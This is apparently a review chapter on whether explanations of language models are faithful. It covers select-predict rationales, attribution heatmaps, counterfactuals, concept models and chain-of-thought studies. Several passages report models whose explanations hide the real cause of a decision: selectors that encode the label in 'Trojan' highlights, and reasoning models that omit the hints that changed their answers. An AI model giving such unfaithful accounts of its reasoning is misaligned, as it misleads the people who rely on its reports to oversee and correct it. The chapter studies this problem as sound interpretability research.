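Some researchers have tried to guarantee faithfulness by making the highlight part of the model. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). One part of the system, the selector, reads the whole text and marks some of the words. Another part, the predictor, sees only the marked words and chooses the label:

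prediction = predictor(selector(x) ⊙ x)

In this formula, x is the text, selector(x) is a list with a 1 for each marked token and a 0 for every other token, and ⊙ blanks out the tokens with a 0. Training rewards correct predictions and short highlights, but it includes no labels showing which words are the right ones to mark. Researchers generally accept the highlights of such a select-predict model as faithful because the predictor provably receives no other part of the text.

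Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that a select-predict highlight can fail three kinds of user. Someone who disputes a decision may want to show that the model ignored an important passage. A developer may want to know whether the model used the wrong passage or drew the wrong conclusion from the right one. Someone who doesn't know the answer may want to decide whether to trust the model.

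The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the label itself and signal it by where it places the highlight. For example, it can mark the beginning of every positive review and the end of every negative one. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because the highlight carries information in a way its reader would not suspect. The selector can also signal the label by which words it marks, such as commas for one label and full stops for another. Or it can avoid marking anything typical of the other labels, so that only the label it chose remains.

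Ordinary training can even favour such codes. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied systems that train a selector and a predictor together and penalise each additional feature the selector picks. They proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution picks at most one feature, because its position can convey the label. In their example, an existing method classified images of handwritten digits with 96% accuracy after selecting a single pixel from each, even though one pixel's brightness reveals little about the digit.

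Jacovi and Goldberg looked for hidden codes in text models by training a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the pattern of ones and zeros alone. They tested the original system, a 2019 variant by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH, which trains the selector and predictor one after the other. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent. A dash means there is no result, in some cases because training failed.

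| Texts | Chance | Original system | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 50 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Electronics reviews | 50 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| News articles, four topics | 25 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 5 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Medical trial reports | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

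The pattern nearly always contained some information about the decision, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used it. Even a selector that simply marked each review's verdict could produce different patterns for the two labels, for example if satisfied reviewers tended to give their verdict at the start and dissatisfied ones at the end. Patterns from human annotators would show how much of the 69.1% comes from such differences in where the relevant words appear, but the experiment did not include them.

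The researchers also tried to predict decisions from counts in the highlighted text, such as the number of commas, brackets and capital letters. These counts predicted the decisions better than the same counts from the full text in all nine comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 6.6 percentage points.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a more recent example in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, a beer review in which only a full stop was highlighted. The model correctly classified the reviewer's opinion of the beer's appearance as positive. They say they picked this example because it is striking, but it illustrates how a meaningless token can acquire a meaning. If the selector happens to pick full stops more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, which reinforces the selector's tendency to pick them.

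In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had the selector pick a random 10% of each review and trained a predictor on these fragments. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. The fragments therefore contained little ordinary information about the reviewer's opinion. But the first predictor did much worse on reviews it had not seen in training, so it may have memorised many of the fragments instead of learning a code.

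In a more convincing test, the researchers trained an attacker, a component that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. It succeeded very often against the original system. They then trained the predictor to treat the attacker's choices as uninformative, and the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%. After this training, the highlights also overlapped more with human markings in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by up to nine F1 points. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that overlap is a sign of plausibility, not faithfulness.

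Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, also conclude that select-predict models may be less interpretable than people expect, and call for stricter evaluation.

### A respectable word in place of the real reason

A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review that reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly classifies it as negative because it has learned that "Iran" is a strong sign of a negative review. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. "Disappointed" is a weaker sign, because people also write "not disappointed".

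Suppose the researchers trained the selector to imitate human highlights. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason to think a review is negative, so the training would reward the selector for deciding on "negative" because of "Iran" and then marking "disappointed".

An invented example shows why the predictor relies on the selector's decision. Suppose that 60 of every 100 reviews containing "disappointed" are negative. The selector marks the word in only 50 of the 100, those it has already classified as negative, and 45 of those are in fact negative. A review in which "disappointed" is marked is therefore negative 90% of the time, compared with 60% for all reviews containing the word. The predictor can be more certain because the mark also conveys the selector's hidden decision.

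This highlight is faithful by the usual definition, because the predictor saw only the word "disappointed". But a reader would conclude that the model had made an innocent mistake about one word, and would miss the prejudice against films about Iran. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore see an ethical problem in training models to give plausible explanations. People want to understand a decision, but training for plausibility rewards a model for justifying the decision, whether or not the decision is right.

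The example is fictional, and none of their experiments shows a selector making this kind of substitution. But they argue that a simulatability test might not detect one. If most negative reviews in the test contain an ordinary negative word, readers can predict the model's output well without knowing about the effect of "Iran".

### Summary or evidence?

Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to social attribution, in which people ascribe intentions and human-like reasoning to a model when they see its explanation. They cite a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose participants ascribed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes. Readers similarly assume that highlighted words were chosen for a reason.

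The reason could be to summarise the text before making a decision or to give evidence for a decision already made. These two readings lead to different beliefs:

| What the reader believes about the marked words | Summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose them before it decided | yes | no |
| It chose them without regard to the decision | yes | no |
| They include everything that informed the decision | yes | no |
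| They are enough to reach the decision | yes | yes |
| They support the decision | not necessarily | yes |
| The model chose them after it decided | no | yes |

The difference matters in a long review that calls a plastic book holder nice and sturdy but a little too expensive. Two imaginary models both classify the review as positive, but one highlights only "nice" and the other highlights a range of praise and complaints. If a customer objects that the model ignored the book holder's sturdiness, nobody can check this from the word "nice" alone. The longer highlight seems to settle the matter, but it does so only if it really is a summary.

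A select-predict model encourages users to read its highlight as a summary, because the model appears to choose the words first and then decide. But its selector learns from the same labels as its predictor and may predict the label before selecting any words. In that case, the real order is predict, select, predict. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the design can't guarantee that any of the beliefs in the table are true.

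Reading the highlight as a summary would be safer if the selector were a general-purpose summariser that had never been trained on the task. Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no such model, and such a model might omit details that the task requires. Existing selectors also seem to lose useful information. In 23 of 25 published comparisons, select-predict models made more errors than similar models that read the full text. On IMDB, the original system made 22% more errors. These figures come from different papers, so they don't show which system is best. People, by contrast, can usually mark the reasons for a decision without making a worse decision.

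### What "predict, select, verify" guarantees

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to reverse the order and support only the evidence reading:

1. The predictor reads the full text and makes its prediction.
2. The selector marks some words.
3. The predictor reads only the marked words and must make the same prediction again.

The predictor makes the decision before the selector runs, so the selector cannot influence the decision and the highlight cannot reduce the model's accuracy. The researchers built the predictor from BERT and trained it partly on randomly highlighted texts so that it could handle fragments.

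This works well on the toy model of "not bad". Only the complete phrase passes the check, so the highlight must include "bad", which a heatmap of the Shapley values would leave uncoloured.

In the review about Iran, a misleading highlight can still pass the check. Suppose a predictor adds 5 for "interesting", −2 for "disappointed" and −4 for "Iran". The total is −1, so the prediction is negative. With "Hawaii" instead of "Iran", the total would be 3, and the prediction would be positive. "Disappointed" alone scores −2, which is also negative, so it passes the check, but a reader who sees only that word won't learn that "Iran" made the prediction negative. Jacovi and Goldberg are right that the new order makes dominant selectors, their term for selectors that dictate the decision, impossible. But a selector can still leave out the reason for a decision it did not make. They do say that the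 highlight need not contain all the evidence.

The check can also be too easy to pass. If a model predicts "negative" by default, almost any neutral fragment will reproduce a negative prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2018 study in which Shi Feng and colleagues kept removing words from texts and found that a model's prediction could stay the same with surprisingly few words left. Jacovi and Goldberg also concede that "nice" would be a trivial highlight for the book holder even if it passed the check.

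To find more useful evidence, Jacovi and Goldberg add a contrast case. The user names another label and marks the words that seem to support it. If the predictor doesn't choose that label when given only those words, the user learns that the predictor interprets them differently. If it does choose that label, a program looks for the smallest highlight that contains the user's words and restores the original prediction.

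In the example about Iran, a user who thinks the review is positive might mark "interesting", which scores 5. Adding "Iran" brings the total to 1, and adding "disappointed" instead brings it to 3. The total is negative only when both words are added, so in this contrast case the program has to show "Iran", which the simpler check allowed it to leave out.

One of the researchers' real examples is a business article headed "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit", which the model classified as science and technology. Without the headline, the model correctly classified the article as business, but adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" alone brought back the error. A developer would then know which words to investigate. The paper shows a few such examples but does not test whether contrastive highlights help people understand a model. A brute-force search for the smallest highlight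 also takes a lot of computation for long texts.

### From trained selectors to attribution scores

The experiments described so far tested systems in which a selector and a predictor are trained together. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients calculate scores for a model that has already been trained. They are not trained to encode hidden information in their highlights, so the evidence of hidden codes doesn't automatically apply to them.

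Jacovi and Goldberg discuss heatmaps only briefly. They suggest that people may read the highest-scoring words as evidence for the decision, without assuming that these words are enough to reach it. They also suggest that people may instead read the heatmap as a series of comparisons, each about which of two words matters more. Both suggestions are reasonable, but neither shows that correct scores can produce a misleading highlight.

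A definition by Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, helps to make that case. A highlight encodes information about the label if

P(label | the marked words, and the fact that the method marked them) ≠ P(label | the marked words)

In the "disappointed" example, these probabilities were 90% and 60%. The definition doesn't involve training, so it covers any method that ends by selecting words, including one that displays only the words with the highest Shapley or LIME scores.

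Puli and colleagues tested this on highlights from the language model Llama 3. The texts had the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge each text's opinion of the movie and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

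Exact Shapley values can produce the same kind of highlight. Imagine a model that understands these texts perfectly and outputs 1 for a good film and 0 for a bad one. Each adjective is equally likely to be good or bad, and the two endings are equally common. When a word is missing, the method averages the output over its possible values. For a favourable review the scores are then:

| Adjectives | The one that describes the film | The other one | Ending |
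|---|---|---|---|
| One good, one bad | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| Both good | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |

For an unfavourable review, the signs are reversed. The adjective that describes the film always has the largest score, so a display of only the top item would never include the ending. A reader would then expect that changing the ending makes no difference, although it reverses the verdict whenever one adjective is good and the other is bad. Every score is correct and no selector has learned a code here, so the problem is that the display shows only the top score. A full heatmap would colour the ending in exactly the reviews where changing it matters, which is one reason to show more than the top few words.

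Common tests can miss this fault. Puli and colleagues examine two that remove the highlighted words and check whether the rest still predicts the label. Without the adjective describing the film, the remaining words don't help predict the verdict, so both tests give the highlight a perfect score. Jethani and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which a separate model, trained on texts with random words blanked out, predicts the label from the highlighted words. This test can fail too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes highlights built only from a model's predicted label and statistics about which words go with which label. On film reviews, ten such words were enough to score 83.7%, above the cutoff for detecting a hidden label.

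### "Best Mexican I've ever had!"

Even when no decision is hidden, a reader has to guess how the model interpreted a highlighted word. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022), Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, including Goldberg, analyse these guesses using psychological research on how people explain each other's actions.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. Dirt on its camera made its software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car drove too fast. It then hit an undetected bump and left the road. A full explanation includes what affected the software's reading of the situation (the sign and the dirt), the reading itself (a 50 km/h zone) and any causes that bypassed the software (the bump). It also needs a contrast case, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

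A highlight shows only which part of the input affected the model. Suppose a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the highlight falls on "Mexican". The highlight doesn't show whether the model treated the word as a nationality or as a kind of food. It also doesn't show which changes to the word would affect the classification. The reader might be comparing the review with "Best Indian I've ever had!" or "Best fish I've ever had!", and the model may respond differently to each.

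A score based on deletion compares the review with the same review without "Mexican", but few readers would wonder about "Best I've ever had!". The score could be right for that comparison and still lead a reader to expect the wrong output if "Indian" replaced "Mexican". Jacovi and colleagues give a similar example with a highlighted pronoun. A reader may think the model uses "she" as a sign of gender, when it uses the word to identify the person the sentence is about. The reader will then make wrong predictions about other sentences with the same pronoun.

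Jacovi and Goldberg expect readers to fill such gaps by imagining what they themselves would have meant. Expertise may not prevent this. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2021 study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues in which computer science students also ascribed human-like thinking to an AI system, though less so when its explanations contained no explicit justification.

However, the paper doesn't test any of this on people reading highlights. It analyzes how a "fictional explainee" might understand each kind of explanation. Highlights do leave out information, but this analysis can't show how often people fill it in wrongly. The pilot studies on furniture prices, in which many people misread positive scores, give some indirect evidence that people do.

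### When nothing contradicts the reader's belief

Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it gives the reader a coherent mental model, one that further observations of the AI do not contradict. Someone who thinks the AI treats "Mexican" as a nationality can try "Indian" in its place. If the output isn't what they expected, they can revise their belief and test again. Contradictions are a normal part of this process, and the researchers recommend interactive explanations that let people run such checks.

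By this standard, faithfulness is "useful but not necessary". People accept each other's explanations without proof that they are correct, and a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model probably can't be achieved. Jacovi and Goldberg had rejected plausibility, meaning agreement with what the reader already thinks, as a test of faithfulness. Coherence is different because it requires a mental model to agree with what the AI does.

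The standard's weakness is that people can make many observations without discovering that a belief is false. Someone who thinks "disappointed" explains the negative verdict on the film about Iran could read hundreds of reviews without finding a contradiction, because few reviews mention Iran. Jacovi and colleagues require a "sufficient enough" search for contradictions and leave it to society or regulators to decide how much is sufficient. But the choice of observations matters as much as their number. One test with "Hawaii" would reveal more than a hundred ordinary reviews, and people are unlikely to think of that test if another word is highlighted.

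The comparison with human explanations is also weaker than it seems, because anyone with access to a model can rerun its decision thousands of times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a person's decision. It is therefore reasonable to demand more evidence of faithfulness for a model's explanation than for a person's, especially in a case like the judge's.

Interacting with a model doesn't guarantee that users form a coherent mental model of it either. The participants who edited hotel reviews saw the model respond to every change, but were still poor at predicting its verdicts on new reviews. However, they were trying to reverse verdicts, and might have learned more if they had been asked to test their own beliefs about the model.

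Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, offer a way to keep both standards. They divide an explanation into evidence from the model, such as attention weights or scores, and an interpretation of what that evidence means. They treat the interpretation as a hypothesis that must be testable and can be plausible without being faithful. For example, the score for "Mexican" is evidence, and "the model treats this word as a nationality" is an interpretation. Checking the model's output for "Indian", "Italian" and "fish" would test the interpretation and could show that it is wrong even if the score is correct.

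## Do explanations that go beyond token scores do better?

Several other kinds of explanation include information that a heatmap leaves out, such as the output the model rejected or the way two words combine. Their design addresses some of the criticisms by Miller and by Jacovi and Goldberg, but few studies have tested whether they help people understand a model better. The studies that asked people to predict a language model's output found gains of only a few percentage points.

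### Scores for one output rather than another

A contrastive score measures how much a token favours the model's output P over a chosen alternative Q. Yin and Neubig adapted three ordinary attribution methods to do this. For removal, the formula is

contrastive score of token i = [P(text) − P(text without i)] − [Q(text) − Q(text without i)]

where P(…) and Q(…) are the logits of the two candidate words. The gradient versions use the gradient of the difference between the two logits instead of the gradient of P's logit alone.

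A token that supports both candidates equally scores 0. This removes clutter such as "from" in "Can you stop the dog from", but a reader who forgets the comparison may conclude that "from" has no influence. Each token still gets just one number, so contrastive scores can't show how words combine.

Yin and Neubig first checked whether the scores pick out the word that determines the correct grammatical form. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" determines that the pronoun is "herself" rather than "himself". They recorded the rank of the determining word in each sentence and averaged 1/rank, so an average of 1 means that word always ranked first. For pronoun gender in GPT-2, contrastive removal raised the average from 0.76 to 0.96.

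The contrastive version did worse in some cases. When "this" determines that the next word is "mouse" and not "mice", gradient × input scored 0.98 and its contrastive version 0.51. Ordinary gradient × input tends to favour the word just before the prediction, which is the deciding word here. The contrastive methods generally gained more when the deciding word was further away. These tests assume that GPT-2 uses the words that determine the grammatically correct answer, so they partly measure plausibility.

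Ten graduate students in machine learning then made 4,000 predictions about which of two possible next words GPT-2 had preferred. They saw the text each time and, in most conditions, a heatmap. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the texts.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
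| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Removal | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive removal | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrastive versions did about 1.5 points better than the ordinary ones, which Yin and Neubig report as significant (p = 0.050). This is weak evidence, because each row of the table is based on only 800 guesses, and by a simple calculation the difference between two rows has a margin of error of about 4.7 points. Their statistical model also shows a gain where GPT-2 was right and no reliable gain where it was wrong (p = 0.46), but the averages in the table show the opposite pattern.

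The students had some sense of when a contrastive explanation helped. With contrastive removal, they guessed the model's prediction correctly 70.5% of the time when they called the explanation useful and 53.7% of the time when they didn't. But each explanation was for the same prediction they were guessing, so the test doesn't show that they learned anything they could apply to a new text.

### Contrastive heatmaps of real failures

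Tan, Zhang and colleagues (*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, 2026) applied contrastive scores to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on standard tests of instruction-following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks with tools. They looked for the first wrong token in each answer and compared it with a token that would have led the model back toward a correct answer. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the difference between the two tokens' logits among the earlier tokens.

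In one example, the user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against this choice, whereas in a larger model it clearly did. Someone debugging the smallest model would learn that the instruction had too little influence.

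This kind of analysis was possible for only 17% to 41% of the failures on each test. The rest had no usable pair of tokens, mostly because no single replacement would have led the model to a correct answer. It is hard to ask why the model chose one token rather than another when the mistake lies in a plan or a chain of steps.

Even among 57 usable failures in instruction-following, mathematics and coding, the heatmap didn't help explain 23 (40%). In one, the model was estimating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and wrote a 0 instead of a 1 after "1.4". Colouring the input can't show where the arithmetic went wrong. Tan and colleagues explained some of these failures by tracing the scores through the model's layers, but this requires far more expertise than reading a heatmap.

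The scores were not obviously wrong. In a separate check of 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring tokens always stopped the model from predicting the wrong token, and an average of 1.7 masked tokens was enough. So an expert can be unable to explain a failure even when the scores identify influential tokens.

The study relied on two annotators, rather than independent readers, to judge whether each heatmap explained the failure. Before they discussed their criteria, they agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases, 50% of the mathematics cases and 47% of the coding cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a further set of coding cases. They needed to discuss how to interpret the heatmaps even though they knew the right answers and had studied the method.

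### Scores for pairs of words

Interaction scores measure what two words do together beyond what each does alone. In the toy model from the first section, where "not bad" has an output of +1, the interaction is

f("not bad") − f("not") − f("bad") + f(empty) = 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4

"Bad" lowers the output by 2 when it stands alone and raises it by 2 after "not". The interaction is the difference between these two effects, which is 4. A reader can work out all four outputs from the interaction and the separate effects of "not" (−1) and "bad" (−2). For example, the output for "not bad" is −1 − 2 + 4 = 1.

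The interaction also explains why the attribution methods disagreed about "bad". Removal adds the entire interaction to the separate effect of each word, giving 3 for "not" and 2 for "bad". Shapley values add only half of it to each, giving 1 and 0. Neither heatmap shows that the scores come mostly from the combination of the two words.

A negative interaction can mean that two words overlap. If either of two words of praise is enough to change an output from 0 to 1, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, although both words are favourable. A reader who sees only the minus sign may think the words work against each other.

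Pair scores also quickly become unmanageable, since a 200-word text has 19,900 pairs. If a program shows only the largest interactions, the reader has to guess the rest. Even all the pair scores together don't describe a model completely. A three-word text has eight versions, counting every way of removing words, but the empty output, three single effects and three pair scores make only seven numbers. Sun and colleagues compared formats using student models, which can't replace a test with people, and found that word pairs taught the models no more than single words did, though linked phrases did better.

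### Scores for phrases the reader chooses

Scoring whole phrases avoids splitting a score between "New" and "York", and it keeps the number of scores small. If "not bad" is treated as a single unit, its score is 1, the difference between the output for the phrase and the output for empty text. This suits a reader who wants to know what the phrase contributes, but it hides that deleting "not" would reverse the model's output.

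*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that lets users choose the phrases. They start with words, sentences or paragraphs and then separate out any phrase of interest. The tool deletes random combinations of the phrases, asks the language model for ten answers to each version, and estimates a Shapley value for each phrase from how often the answer changes.

In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish was steak tartare to a customer who didn't want to eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences highlighted the right part of the text. After the user separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", the relevant facts stood out, and a measure of faithfulness based on deleting and inserting text rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

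The scores don't justify Boyle and colleagues' conclusion that the model followed the correct reasoning. Two high scores could mean that the model connected the raw dish with the customer's dislike of raw meat, or that it treated each fact as a separate reason to say no. Measuring the interaction between the two phrases would help distinguish these cases. The interaction is large if the model says no only when both facts are present, and close to zero if each fact adds the same amount to the chance of a no whether or not the other is present.

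Their user study had two stages. In the first, ten people used the tool to build explanations for tasks such as judging reviews and answering questions that require several facts. They rated how much the tool helped them understand the model on a scale from 1 to 7. People with machine learning experience gave it 5.8, and those without gave it 6.3. Those without experience found the tool harder to use, rating its ease of use at 3.0, compared with 5.0 from the experienced users.

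Then four experts compared these human-made explanations with those from two automatic methods and chose the one that best informed them about the model's decision logic and correctness. They chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, and those from the automatic methods 28% and 8% of the time.

This is evidence that people like phrases someone else has selected. Nobody in the study predicted the model's answer to a changed text, so it doesn't show that the experts understood the model better. Letting people choose the phrases may even strengthen their existing beliefs, because they will tend to separate out the words they already consider important. The tool's faithfulness curves offer some protection by showing whether deleting the high-scoring phrases changes the answer.

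### Examples of changed inputs

A counterfactual example shows a changed text and the model's new output, so users can see what change would have made the model choose output Q instead of P. Yin and Neubig distinguish this from a contrastive explanation, which leaves the text unchanged and shows which parts of it favoured P over Q.

Showing users how the model responds to a changed text avoids several problems with heatmaps. There is no score for users to misread or for word length to distort, and no hidden baseline. The example is also certain to be true, because someone has run the model on the changed text. In the invented review of a film about Iran, an example that replaces "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reveal the shortcut.

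The difficulty is choosing which changes to show. A reader who learns that "not bad" scores +1 and "bad" scores −2 may conclude that "not" is a favourable word, although "not" alone scores −1. In a long text, many edits may reverse the output, and a program that shows the smallest may show one the reader would never have wondered about.

Experiments with people have not shown a clear benefit from counterfactual explanations for text. The decision boundary method in Hase and Bansal's study, a form of counterfactual explanation, did not measurably help people predict how a model would classify film reviews. Participants in Arora and colleagues' study edited hotel reviews, in effect producing hundreds of counterfactual examples themselves, but remained poor at predicting how the model would classify new reviews.

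The choice of changes also affects tests of other explanations. Hong and Roth asked people to predict GPT-4's answers to questions changed in seven ways. Before reading any explanation, people predicted 82% of the answers correctly when the change was to a quantifier, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds", but only 36% when the new question contradicted an assumption of the original. A study that uses only one kind of change can therefore make a model look very predictable or very unpredictable.

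Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, warn that some changes to a model's input test something other than its explanation. For example, a model might say that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explain this by comparing their weights. That explanation can't show whether the model will also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't mention dollar bills. For their own tests, they used real records that differed in at most two details.

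### Scoring ideas instead of word forms

Concept-level explanations describe a model's behaviour in terms of ideas. The word "concept" covers quite different things, however. For Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, a concept is a word in the prompt that carries a lot of meaning, such as a noun or verb. Their method, ConceptX, ignores words like "the" and "of". It replaces random sets of the remaining words, usually with neutral alternatives, and runs the language model on each version. The score is

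score of concept c = average similarity with c present − average similarity with c replaced

Similarity here means how close the new reply is in meaning to a target, as measured by a separate program. The target can be the model's original reply or an aspect the user wants to investigate, such as "woman". Comparing meanings addresses a weakness of ordinary scores for generated text, which treat a paraphrase as a different output.

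To test ConceptX, Amara and colleagues wrote 240 instructions that end with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and tend to produce stereotyped replies. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases. TokenSHAP, which approximates Shapley values for all tokens, did so in fewer than 10%.

ConceptX has an advantage in this comparison because it leaves out function words, which could otherwise rank above "woman". The version that did best was also given "woman" or "man" as its target, so the user had already specified the suspected word. A top rank for the planted word may not always be correct, either. GPT-4o mini gave the gender word less importance than the other models did, which the researchers take as a sign that it was less biased. If they are right, a low rank was correct for some of its replies.

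The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss negation. If it treated "bad" as a concept and "not" as a function word, it would always keep "not" in the text. For the toy model, it would then compare "not bad" with "not" and correctly give "bad" a favourable effect of 2. But it would give no score to "not", the word that makes "bad" favourable, so a reader would have no explanation for the number.

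ConceptX can help people change what a model does. When the researchers deleted the word with the highest ConceptX score from prompts designed to get harmful replies out of a Mistral model, the attacks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 46% with no defence and 38% after deleting a random word. But the researchers could do this without understanding why the word mattered, and the study did not test whether readers could predict the models' replies.

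### A model built around named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take a more radical approach. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, whose last step passes through a large set of concepts. Some of these have names, such as a topic or a tone of voice, and the rest have none. Here a concept is a quantity inside the model. The logit of each candidate word y is an exact sum:

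logit of y = contributions of named concepts + contributions of unnamed concepts + remainder

Each named concept's contribution to the logit of y is its strength in the current text multiplied by a fixed number that measures how much the concept favours y. If a concept about pets adds 2 to the logit of "barking", switching it off lowers that logit by exactly 2, as long as everything else stays the same. Subtracting each concept's contribution to one candidate word from its contribution to another would give a contrastive explanation in terms of concepts.

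This fills a gap that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. In their example of a restaurant review, if a model had separate concepts for nationalities and kinds of food, users could see which meaning of "Mexican" contributed to its output.

Steerling-8B also makes deletion more meaningful. It was trained to reconstruct randomly masked words, so it has learned to handle text with a word masked out, while ordinary models often haven't.

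But the exact sum covers only the final step. An ordinary neural network still computes how strongly each concept is present, and the concept scores don't explain how. The unnamed concepts greatly outnumber the named ones, and a reader can't interpret what they contribute to the sum. A name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution to the logit would be correct, but the reader would miss the influence of gender.

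The concept names were also tested on people. For 100 concepts, annotators saw words that are unusually common in texts labelled with the concept and tried to name what the words had in common. In 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they called the words incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The names in the concept library, which a language model had written, averaged 3.98. Names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged between 2.08 and 2.72.

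So people can recognise many of the concepts, and the names generally fit. But the word lists came from the labelled texts, not from Steerling-8B's internal activity, so the study doesn't show that a concept means the same thing inside the model. Participants also didn't have to predict the model's outputs, and someone who knows what "Mediterranean cuisine" means might still be unable to guess what the model will write next.

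Building in the concepts lowers performance somewhat. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This approach also can't explain the models people already use, because a developer has to adopt it during training.

### Does a model's stated reasoning show what drove its answer?

A written rationale is the most natural kind of explanation to read. It can include a contrast case, focus on one or two causes and describe how facts combine, and users can ask follow-up questions, so it meets nearly all of Miller's requirements. But a model can write a convincing reason that played no part in producing its answer.

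In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's step-by-step reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, a reader of the reasoning would have believed that the model had worked out the answer from the question.

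Mayne and colleagues object that tests which provoke a particular failure become uninformative once newer models stop falling for it. They quote Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to which "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Their alternative is to ask whether a rationale helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case:

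gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a rationale raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it supplies 10 of the 30 missing points, a gain of 33%.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The model answered a question about one case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for the other case, which differed in one or two details. Reading the explanation raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. The conclusion was the same when they read the model's step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanation it wrote for users.

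The rationales also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a rationale contains some information about the model that wrote it. The result qualifies the finding in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* that another model's reasoning was nearly as useful, though the two papers used different tasks and comparisons.

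In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the rationale led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The smallest models had the highest rates, but the rate was still 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

In one of these cases, a moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive straight on again. Each model answered each case only once, so some reversals may be random, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

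Hidden social bias did not account for most of the misleading rationales. In predictions of people's income, rationales were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when the second person had a different level of education. A different sex, race or age made almost no difference. The models apparently explained poorly how they used the details that mattered most to the task.

### Can people predict a model from its rationale?

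A rationale might improve an observer's predictions just by helping the observer understand the case better, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. The observers in the study by Mayne and colleagues were language models, so the results don't show how much rationales would help a person.

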